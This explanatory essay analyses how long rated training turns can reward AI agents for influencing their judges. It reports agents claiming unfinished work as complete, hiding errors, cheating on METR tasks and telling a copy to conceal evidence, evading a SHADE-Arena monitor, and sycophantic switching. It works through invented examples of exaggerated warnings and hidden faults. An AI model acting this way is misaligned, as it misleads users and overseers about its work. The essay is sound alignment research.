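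In a less innocent case, a user asked for a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed according to the computer's clock. Instead of asking the user about this, the model speculated that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date. Anthropic found these cases concerning because they implied that the model prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. It found no clear cases of such open speculation in the final model, which also behaved better overall than its predecessors.

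Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model's belief about the grader changes what it does, which a few cases can't show. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, then trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents. For some copies, the documents described company leaders who prefer honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. For others, the documents reversed the two preferences. A model that follows the leaders should be more honest in the first case, and one that follows the grader should be more honest in the second.

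In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late snapshot, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, the preference for the grader also tended to grow during training, while preferences between other authorities changed little. The researchers warn that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, which probably reduced broken promises in both conditions. The gap between the conditions is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

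On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the two snapshots wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so their written reasoning did not reveal every case. Højmark and colleagues varied how much training the model had received but not how much it reasoned before each answer, so their results can't separate the effect of long chains from that of more training.

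For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, Anthropic looked for signs of grader awareness in the model's internal activity. It used a tool that translates this activity into short descriptions, and checked the results with a second method because the tool's descriptions can include made-up details. The tests used coding tasks from training and a somewhat different version of the model from the one released.

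The model was often aware of a grader on tasks whose automated graders seemed easy to exploit, and this awareness increased during training. Usually the model seemed only to represent that someone would grade it, but in a minority of cases it seemed to consider how its work would look to the grader. It almost never wrote this down, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought flagged far fewer cases.

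The researchers suppressed this awareness inside the model to find out whether it affected behaviour. The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. The rewards for behaviour also fell, which suggests that these habits had been earning reward. The substance of the code changed little. Anthropic regards the effects as mainly superficial and saw no significant harm to the model's alignment. The awareness was also much weaker in records of real use inside the company.

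The habits are small, but they are a clear example of training on outcomes rewarding presentation. If a grader gives higher marks to a report that includes a claim of careful work, the model gets credit for the claim whether or not it is true.

### Whether more reasoning makes it worse

In most of the available comparisons, turning on long reasoning makes models less sycophantic. We would expect the opposite if long reasoning mainly helped them please people. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, asked six models roughly 3,000 questions with a correct answer and roughly 3,000 without one. They posed each question in a neutral version, one in which the user suggested an answer, and one that attributed the suggestion to an authority such as a Stanford professor. For each version, they asked the model either to answer directly or to reason step by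 step first. On questions with a correct answer, the suggestion was always wrong.

The table shows how often a model switched to the wrong suggestion on questions it had answered correctly without one.

| Model | User's hint, direct answer | User's hint, with reasoning | Authority's hint, direct answer | Authority's hint, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
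| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced switching in five of the six models, sometimes by a factor of four. It increased switching in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, especially on questions the model had originally got wrong, where switching with a user's hint rose from 25.2% to 45.3%. The comparison is weaker for o3-mini because that model reasons privately even when the prompt asks for a direct answer.

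When reasoning did end in agreement, it could make the agreement harder to spot. Feng and colleagues found chains that reached the suggested answer through miscalculations, invented facts or one-sided arguments. Chains written with a suggested answer in the prompt closely resembled neutral ones in length, grammar and tone. The internal leanings of three open models also shifted during the reasoning, so the chains were not simply justifications for an answer already fixed at the start.

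Rationalizing a wrong answer also takes some skill. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports that stronger models followed wrong hints more often than weaker ones on one set of hard mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints on 24–32% of easier problems but never on the hard ones, probably because it couldn't construct plausible reasoning that led to the wrong answers. The models differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show that longer reasoning was responsible.

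*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models that reason about images. From a set of 462 questions, the researchers kept for each model only those it answered correctly without pressure. When a user then proposed a wrong answer, the models adopted it between 17% and 60% of the time on average, depending on the model. The length of the chain of thought was only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the answer was sycophantic.

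The content of the chain strongly affected the answer. On mathematics problems, the researchers replaced the reasoning a model had written under pressure with what it had written without pressure, then let it answer again. This restored the correct answer in 79.2% of the cases where the model had given in. A chain of thought can evidently lead a model to adopt the user's opinion or keep it from doing so, and a longer chain does not reliably do either.

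These experiments measure agreement with a user after training. To test within-turn planning directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same tasks with the same judge, allow each copy a different amount of reasoning, and measure how often the judge approves their wrong answers. None of these studies does that, so none isolates the effect of reasoning length on how a model learns to influence its judge.

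Anthropic varied how much Claude Opus 4.8 could reason in tests against an automated judge, though these tests took place after training. In one test, SHADE-Arena, the model must complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without raising the suspicion of a second model that monitors it. When the monitor could read its reasoning, Opus 4.8 succeeded in just over 1% of attempts, and more reasoning made little difference. When it could reason in a scratchpad hidden from the monitor, it succeeded in 12%.

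In a related comparison, Anthropic found a success rate of 4.0% when the model did not reason at length and 1.3% when it did, with the monitor able to read everything in both cases. The rate probably fell because Opus 4.8 usually revealed the side task in its reasoning, mentioning it in about 93% of attempts at the highest reasoning setting. In this test, hiding the reasoning from the monitor made far more difference than lengthening it. The researchers had instructed the model to evade the monitor, so the figures reflect its ability to do so when told to, rather than what training had taught it to want.

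## Tool use and hours-long runs under one rating

In an *agentic run*, a model searches files, runs programs and sends messages within a single rated turn. This gives it more ways to affect its rating than a chain of thought does, because its early actions can change the evidence the judge later sees. If the model can write to the judge during the run, it can also change the judge's opinion of the work.

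### How long agents work without interruption

Most runs are short, but the longest have grown quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same.

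The growth was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users were probably learning to trust the agent with more ambitious tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and the new users brought a wider mix of work.

In Anthropic's data, a turn ends when the agent asks the user a question, but a rated turn can continue past the question. If an agent works for 20 minutes, asks a question, works for another 20, asks again and finishes after 20 more, Anthropic's method counts three 20-minute turns. If the developer gives the whole session one rating, it is a single rated turn for training, with an hour of work and two exchanges with the user.

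Agents released later in 2026 can run for much longer. Ballerano (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*, reports that Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 as capable of programming sessions that last days, after which people review the finished project. In Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), early testers of the OpenAI model found that it stayed coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread.

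Better models don't always run for longer, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in simulations on a test of computer use, the new model needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also scored lower. A faster agent can be rated sooner, but the rating may still cover as many decisions.

### Human hours and machine hours

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a well-known measure of the tasks AI can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert would need, though people often mistake it for the agent's running time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, averages their successful times, and fits a curve for each agent that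 relates the human time to the agent's chance of success. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. An agent working five times as fast as an expert would finish the expert's 12-hour task in 2.4 hours.

The measure also differs from the size of a rated turn because METR looks for long tasks that are hard to split up, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them separately. But a developer could put all thousand problems under one rating, which would make them a single, very long rated turn.

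Horizons have risen fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces them from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of its upper limit. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

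Cheating has made the measurement even harder. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. The model's estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs that involved cheating.

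| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. An automatic scorer that failed to detect the cheating would have produced the result in the bottom row, and training with that scorer would have rewarded the cheating.

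In November, METR published new measurements in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

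Figures from inside AI companies are lower than the horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which is about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's trend are more than thirty times as long. Some of the gap arises because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR's human testers also take longer because they lack the background that a company's own staff would have.

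For training, failures matter as much as successes. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks in October. An agent that fails usually still submits some work and an account of what it did, and that account can describe a partial result accurately or make it sound complete. This will happen often when developers train agents on tasks near the limit of the agents' ability, and the ratings will train the agents to write one kind of account or the other.

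### Where the reward falls

Developers publish much less about how long agents' runs are during training than about how long they are in use. *Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is one open example. It describes a web-search agent whose runs grew during training to more than 40 tool calls and 150,000 tokens. The reward came only at the end, for the final answer, with no separate penalty for a search that led nowhere or bonus for one that found the crucial page.

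For some tasks, a program can decide the final reward by running hidden tests or comparing the answer with a known solution. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where such checks exist, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. In those cases, a person or another model has to judge the result, often from the agent's own description.

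Test programs and human readers reward different shortcuts. The wording of a report doesn't affect test results, so an agent judged by tests gains nothing from a persuasive summary but can gain a lot from finding out what the tests contain. When a person reads the report, its presentation also affects the rating. Replacing that person with a model may not help much on the hardest material. In one of METR's new tasks, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

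### When the judge sees only the finished work

If nobody looks at the work until the run is over, the agent can't influence the judge along the way. But it produces nearly everything the judge will examine, including the tests, the logs, the files and the report describing them.

In an invented example, a company asks an agent to move 50 billing reports to a new database. At its 12th tool call, the agent writes a script to compare each new report with the old one. It has the script count rows, which is quicker than comparing the amounts but misses wrong amounts. Three hundred calls later, the agent states that all 50 reports passed the comparison, and the judge gives it a high rating. The statement is true, but the choice of script, made hours earlier, misled the judge, and the final rating reinforces that choice along with the rest of the run.

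Training will make the weaker script more common even if the agent planned none of this, because runs that count rows will tend to end with cleaner reports and higher ratings. An agent that chose the script because it expected the result to look good would be a clearer case of within-turn planning, but it would receive the same reward.

Longer runs can also increase the expected reward for hiding a known error. Suppose the agent transfers each report correctly 98% of the time, and the judge opens 10 reports at random, regardless of the total. The judge gives 1 if the work appears complete, 0.5 if the agent admits that one report is wrong, and 0 if the judge finds an error the agent hid. The table shows how the results change as the number of reports grows. The last two columns apply to runs with exactly one faulty report.

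| Reports in the job | Chance of at least one error | Chance that the judge finds a single hidden error | Average rating if the agent hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 33% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 64% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 87% | 10% | 0.9 |

Admitting the error earns 0.5 in every row. Training on jobs of 10 reports would therefore teach the agent to disclose its errors, while training on jobs of 50 would teach it to hide them. Errors are also more common in the longer job, so the agent would get more practice at hiding them. The incentive to hide errors grows in this example because the judge opens a smaller share of the reports in larger jobs. If the judge always opened half of them, hiding and admitting a single error would earn the same at every size.

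### When the agent reaches the judge during the run

Many agents communicate with people while they work, by asking questions, posting progress updates and sending email. If one of those people also gives the final rating, the agent has repeated opportunities to influence that person within a single rated turn.

In another invented example, Elena asks an agent on Monday to rebuild her company's website by Friday, when she will rate the work. The job is on schedule, but the agent exaggerates and tells her on Monday that the old site is in terrible condition and that Friday looks doubtful. Elena is annoyed, and would rate that message 0.3 by itself, compared with 0.7 for an accurate one. On Friday the agent delivers an ordinary website on time, and she is so relieved that she gives it 0.9. Without Monday's warning, she would have given the same website 0.7.

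If Elena rates each message separately and training is myopic between them, the exaggeration loses 0.4 and gets no credit for Friday's relief, so training discourages it. If she instead gives one rating on Friday, the exaggeration gains 0.2. Bob's case has the same structure, since his first exposure to conspiracy theories lowered the reward and the benefit came later, but here the agent changes Elena's expectations rather than her values.

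The effects of messages can also add up. Suppose each reassuring update closes a tenth of the remaining gap between Elena's confidence in the agent and complete confidence. Six updates would close 47% of the original gap, and twelve would close 72%. Real people might become suspicious or stop reading, so this calculation may overstate the effect. Still, an agent can influence the rating more if it can send twelve messages beforehand instead of one.

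The agent may also learn from Elena's replies that she checks how the site looks on a phone and never opens the accessibility settings. It can use this to serve her better, or to work out which faults she won't notice. Earlier in the turn, it could only have guessed this from her original request. Similarly, if the agent asks Elena to choose between two designs, it gets information it needs, but she may later be reluctant to criticize a choice that was partly her own.

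Agents in real use do stop to consult people. When Anthropic classified why Claude Code stopped, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons were to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%). Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These stops let people correct the agent, and Anthropic regards them as an important form of oversight. The data contain no evidence that the agent used them to improve its ratings.

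Whether training rewards such influence depends on how developers collect the ratings. Hours of a real person's attention are expensive, so a developer might have another model play the user and a separate grader score the result. Winning over the simulated user would then raise the reward only if it changed the grader's score, for instance because the grader read the user's thanks in the transcript.

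An agent can also interact with an automated judge before the run ends. In one of METR's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol could make intermediate submissions, and it hid code in them that revealed information about the tests that it was not supposed to see. This let the model learn the judge's standards while it still had time to use them, though it did not change those standards the way Monday's message changed Elena's.

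### Incomplete work reported as finished

Misleading reports at the end of a run are better documented than influence on people during it. An April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, gives a researcher's detailed account of using Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 for large projects, often with little supervision. On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. Its reports tended to list everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, and to omit or play down what was missing. The parts it skipped were usually the harder ones, where a failure would have been visible and a program could not easily check the result.

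In one case, the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits, and to make it interruptible at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but did not make the program use them, add the interruptions or do any testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the researcher asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no.

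In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines, and the script printed errors showing that it had failed. The agent said the task was done. The researcher discovered the problem only by trying to use the machines.

Using a second AI as a reviewer helped, but Redwood Research describes reports that convinced reviewers the agent had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. The reviewers' scores could be surprisingly poor measures of real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. If a developer used such a reviewer to assign rewards in training, the runs that cheated would receive higher rewards.

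These are one researcher's observations, and the essay gives few rates. It warns that the work was unusual because it was often hard to check and at the limit of what the models could do. People who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming should see fewer such problems. Some other users told the author that OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, oversold its work less but was less competent on loosely specified tasks.

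Researchers could check how general the problem is by giving agents a large task, measuring how well the results perform, and comparing those measurements with what the agents report.

### Whether longer runs bring more misreporting

Several observations suggest that the problem grows with the length of the run, though none isolates the effect of length. Redwood Research found that Opus 4.5 tended to leave work unfinished near the end of its 200,000-token context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). Opus 4.6 has a million-token window, and the same behaviour tended to appear later, at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens.

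If the amount of work were the cause, we would expect both models to falter at about the same point. The difference suggests that the space left in the context window matters, or that the newer model had improved. The essay proposes that training may have penalized long runs, or that runs which overflowed the window failed and earned no reward. Either would teach a model to stop early. That could explain why the agent stopped, but a model can stop early and still state plainly what it left out.

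METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol also suggest that the model cheats more on long tasks. When METR excluded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of its informative long tasks, so the model had cheated in every run of those tasks. METR normally runs each task six times. However, it did not publish cheating rates by task length. Long tasks are also the hardest, so a model that cheats when it can't find an honest solution would cheat more on them even if length itself had no effect.

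In Redwood Research's experience, agents cheated more often when more agent labour went into a task. The author thinks this is only partly because large tasks have other features that encourage cheating, since cheating also increased when several agents attempted the same task and a reviewer picked the best result. Picking the best result would favour cheating even if each agent cheated no more often. If agents cheat on 10% of attempts and those attempts always look best, the chosen result comes from cheating 10% of the time with one attempt and 57% of the time with eight.

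Longer runs would produce more reports with errors even if the agent had no incentive to mislead. Suppose an agent accidentally misdescribes 1% of its steps. A report on 10 steps would then have about a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and a report on 200 steps would have an 87% chance. To detect an incentive, researchers therefore need to measure the error rate per step and check whether errors make the agent's work look better more often in long runs than in short ones.

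People also supervise complex work less closely. In Anthropic's data from customers who build their own agents, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving each action becomes less practical as the number of actions grows. Experienced Claude Code users let it act without approval in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the share for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching for problems. That may catch an agent heading in the wrong direction, but it is less likely to reveal that the agent didn't write a test.

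### Intent, carelessness and learned style

An agent may write a misleading report because it means to deceive, because it didn't check its work, or because it learned in training to write confident reports whatever happened. If the judge doesn't notice that the report is misleading, it could earn the same high rating in all three cases, so training could reinforce any of these causes. But the causes need different remedies, and they would probably develop differently as models become more capable.

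Carelessness alone doesn't explain the evidence well. A careless agent would sometimes report failure when it had succeeded, or worry about work that was fine. Redwood Research almost never saw an agent express doubt about the quality of its own work, and agents that admitted failure tended to blame something outside their control. The agent that set up the machines could see the error messages, and when asked afterwards, it knew that the script had failed.

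Carelessness can still be part of the explanation. Redwood Research found that agents were reluctant to test finished programs end to end and preferred narrow tests that were likely to pass. An agent that avoids end-to-end tests can sincerely believe its work is sound. The essay suggests that failed tests had coincided with low rewards in training, so the model learned to avoid situations in which tests might fail. If so, training produced the carelessness.

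Deliberate deception is harder to establish. When the researcher asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. An agent determined to deceive would be more likely to keep up the pretence. The quick admission suggests that the information was available, but we can't tell from it whether the agent was considering that information when it wrote the report. The question may have caused the model to reread its instructions and compare them with its work for the first time.

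Under pressure, the same models sometimes went further and made false claims. The researcher set up a check that let the agent stop only after it wrote that it had completed a full checklist, and it sometimes wrote this without completing the checklist. When reviewers pointed out missing work, agents cited time limits that did not exist. Redwood Research nonetheless says it has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. It attributes most of the behaviour to a mix of habits that did well in training, combined with motivated reasoning, and says the most likely cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks.

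That diagnosis is compatible with Anthropic's grader-awareness experiments, which suppressed a model's internal representation of a grader and mostly changed presentation. It is still a guess, since the essay's author could observe the models' behaviour but not their training. To separate habit from strategy, researchers could vary what an agent believes about its reader, as Højmark and colleagues did with a grader's preferences. An agent with a learned style should write the same glowing report whether it expects the reader to inspect every file or skim the summary. If the report became more candid for the careful reader, that would be evidence that the agent was adjusting it to what the reader was likely to catch.

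Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour is harder to attribute to style. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR include attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. Such an instruction implies some representation of what the evidence would reveal and of someone who might find it. METR gives no figure for how often this happened. OpenAI had the right to review what METR published, although METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

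Newer models have improved on at least one related measure. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when tested without the safeguards used in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test covers an agent's actions, not its reports about them. METR had also warned, when it evaluated Sol, that a sharp drop in visible misconduct could mean either that a model had stopped misbehaving or that it had learned to avoid detection. METR said that telling these apart would require much deeper access to a company's internal systems than evaluators normally get before a release.

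## When a longer turn adds an incentive to influence the judge

Lengthening a turn can strengthen the incentive to influence the judge, leave it unchanged or weaken it. Some earlier researchers recommended short horizons as a protection, others gave examples in which influence is already rewarded within a single step, and one suggested that a longer horizon can remove certain kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by showing that the horizon has three separate effects.

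Influence here means any departure, good or bad, from how the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions would have developed if the system had done nothing. An incentive to influence exists when every policy that earns the maximum reward produces such a departure.

### More kinds of influence, and more time to profit

Some influence takes several steps, such as teaching someone a difficult concept or gradually changing their tastes. A system trained on four-step episodes can't carry out influence that takes five or more steps during training, so training can't reward it. Ten-step episodes make some of this influence possible, along with everything that was possible in four steps.

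A longer horizon also gives influence time to repay its cost. The person may dislike what the system does at first, and the system could have used those steps to earn reward in other ways. Suppose influence takes k steps, costs C in total over those steps, and then adds g to the reward at every later step. It pays once the horizon is longer than

k + C/g

With Bob's scores, k = 1, C = 100 + 10 and g = 100 − 10. The threshold is therefore about 2.2 steps, which is why influencing him starts to be worthwhile at three steps.

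Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for finite models in which the person has two cognitive states and every action has a fixed result. In a situation the system can reach, one action permanently moves the person from the first state to the second. The person rates each step in whatever state they are in at the time, and the total reward is the sum of these ratings. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after this change than it ever could by leaving the person alone, and the horizon is long enough, then every policy that maximizes the total reward changes the person.

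The proof uses the same comparison as the formula. Bringing about the change causes a fixed loss, while the benefit grows with the horizon and eventually exceeds that loss. The theorem does not specify how long that takes. If the change loses 1,000 and then gains 1 per step, it takes more than a thousand steps, which is longer than most turns. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he returns to his natural state when the system stops exposing him, but the reasoning still works for a system that never stops.

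### Harm that appears later

The third effect reduces influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' models, a recommender system can offer ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns a higher reward at first, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead accounts for the later losses and chooses news.

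YouTube changed its recommendations in 2012 partly for this reason. *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) explains that the system had been choosing videos by how many clicks they got, although a thumbnail or title can misrepresent a video. In a later post for video makers, YouTube said it now favoured videos that increased viewing time, including time spent on the videos people watched afterwards. Total viewing time rose immediately. YouTube said years later that the number of views fell by 20%.

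YouTube changed what it measured as well as how far ahead it looked, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of a longer horizon. Counting the minutes spent on a single video would also have penalized videos that people abandon after a few seconds. The new measure also counted time that people regretted, since they sometimes stay up too late watching videos. YouTube responded by asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted time as valuable only if the video received four or five. Carroll and colleagues warn more generally that a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait may reward encouraging addictive viewing, which takes longer to establish.

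Even a long horizon doesn't protect the last step. Carroll and colleagues work out the best policy for a clickbait run of fixed length. The policy offers news until the final step, then switches to clickbait because no later ratings are at stake. Similarly, if the judge discovers a problem after rating an agent's final report, the discovery can't lower that rating.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of collecting feedback after the rater learns the consequences. They trained one version of a shopping assistant on feedback from a simulated customer who didn't know how the purchase had turned out. For the other version, the customer first learned the simulated outcome, such as whether a television really had the resolution they needed. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, then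 rated it again after those who had bought an item learned whether it met their requirement.

| Assistant's training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Average benefit | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The benefit score is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an item that lacks the required feature, and up to 1 for buying a suitable item, depending on its price. By this measure, the first assistant's customers would have done better on average if they had bought nothing, yet their immediate ratings were as high as the other group's.

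Delaying the rating helped because it gave the judge new information, which a longer turn does not necessarily do. If an agent works for six hours instead of one, and the judge still rates its report as soon as it is delivered, the judge may see no more of the consequences than before. The extra hours help if problems surface in that time, for instance when the agent has to build on its own faulty code.

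### Influence that pays only at middle lengths

Carroll and colleagues give a numerical example that shows all three effects. Influencing a person takes two steps, each of which earns the system −10. The influenced person then gives a rating of 9 for the next step, and the rating falls by one point per step until it becomes negative. If the system leaves the person alone, it earns 1 at every step. The system has to continue as it began, so there are only two policies to compare.

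For a horizon of H steps, where H is greater than 2, influence earns

−20 + 9 + 8 + 7 + … = −½H² + 11½H − 41

and leaving the person alone earns H.

| Steps | Total from influence | Total from leaving the person alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Influence is not yet possible |
| 2 | −20 | 2 | Influence loses |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Influence loses |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence pays |
| 11 | 25 | 11 | Influence pays |
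| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence pays |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Influence loses |

Influencing the judge is the better policy only in episodes of 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening episodes from 4 steps to 10 would therefore create the incentive, but lengthening them further to 20 would remove it.

Carroll and colleagues expect that, as the horizon grows, many kinds of influence will first become possible, then become optimal and stay so. But no rule covers every case, and they construct an artificial example in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one.

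### A single rating at the end

In that example, the person rates every step and training adds up the ratings, whereas a rated turn gets one rating at the end. This difference in timing does not matter by itself. Carroll and colleagues prove that any way of scoring a whole run can be converted into a single reward at the end, with zero reward before it, without changing which policies are best, as long as the system can take the run's history into account.

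Adding feedback along the way need not change the best policy either. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language-model agent, rewards only the final result. It also proves that developers could add a reward at every step without changing which policy is best, if the added reward has the form

Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where Φ is a score for how promising a situation looks, set to zero at the end. Over the whole run these differences cancel, leaving only the score of the starting situation, which the agent can't affect. An agent trained with this feedback would receive a reward at every step and still have the same incentive to influence the judge.

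The result depends much more on whose point of view the final rating reflects. If the judge added up their reactions along the way, influencing them would earn a higher rating than not doing so in runs of 6 to 15 steps, as before. But if the judge rescores the whole run by the standard they hold after being influenced, the two steps that earned −10 at the time are worth 11 and 10. Influence then earns a higher rating as soon as it is possible, at two steps, and continues to do so up to 20 steps.

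A judge's early displeasure therefore discourages attempts at influence only if it lasts until the rating. Elena was annoyed by Monday's exaggerated warning about her website, but by Friday she was relieved. Winning her over still takes time that the agent could have spent working on the website.

Suppose a model's rating starts at 0, each hour of work closes half the remaining gap to a perfect 1, and one hour spent influencing the judge adds 0.1. In a three-hour turn, working throughout gives a rating of 0.875, while two hours of work and one of influence give 0.85. In a four-hour turn, working throughout gives about 0.94, while three hours of work and one of influence give 0.975. Influence now gives the higher rating because the fourth hour of work would add only about 0.06. A longer turn reduces what the model gives up by spending an hour on influence when the work has reached diminishing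 returns, but not when the task needs every extra hour.

### The limit at the end of the turn

However long a turn is, training gives no credit for what happens after its rating. Carlsmith makes this point in *Scheming AIs* about month-long episodes. Training would directly penalize a model for ignoring consequences later in the month, but not for ignoring the distant future. It would also penalize a model that gave up reward within the month for some later goal, just as it would in a five-minute episode.

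This limit rules out less as turns get longer. Carlsmith notes that a model seeking reward within a month-long episode would have an incentive to support efforts to seize control of the reward process, if those efforts would increase its reward within the month. Influencing one customer takes far less time, and Elena's case needed only five days.

Carlsmith also suspects that training on long episodes makes a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, because the model gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences. He calls part of this a hazy intuition that he can't easily justify. If he is right, the end of the turn would limit a model's plans less than we would expect from the rewards alone.

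### Judges the agent can't reach

*Agent Incentives* (2021) gives an exact test for where a system could still have an incentive to influence a judge who sees nothing until the run is over. The test uses a diagram with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. The system can have an incentive to control something, such as a user's opinions, if and only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that thing to its reward. Even with such a path, whether the incentive exists depends on the specific effects the arrows represent. The test covers a single decision, so it applies most directly when the whole rated turn counts as one decision.

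If the agent can't reach the judge until the run is over, it can't affect its rating by changing the judge's opinions partway through. It can still influence the judge through the finished work, because its choices affect the report, which affects what the judge believes and therefore the rating. Even a one-paragraph answer can influence the judge this way, so extra length doesn't create the possibility. A longer run adds to the incentive if it lets the agent control more of the evidence, as when an agent wrote the script that checked its own billing reports.

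An agent can also influence the judge through other people. An agent that never writes to Elena might impress one of her colleagues, who praises its work to her on Thursday. To show that the agent can't influence the judge, a developer would have to consider everyone the agent can contact.

### Programs and reward models as judges

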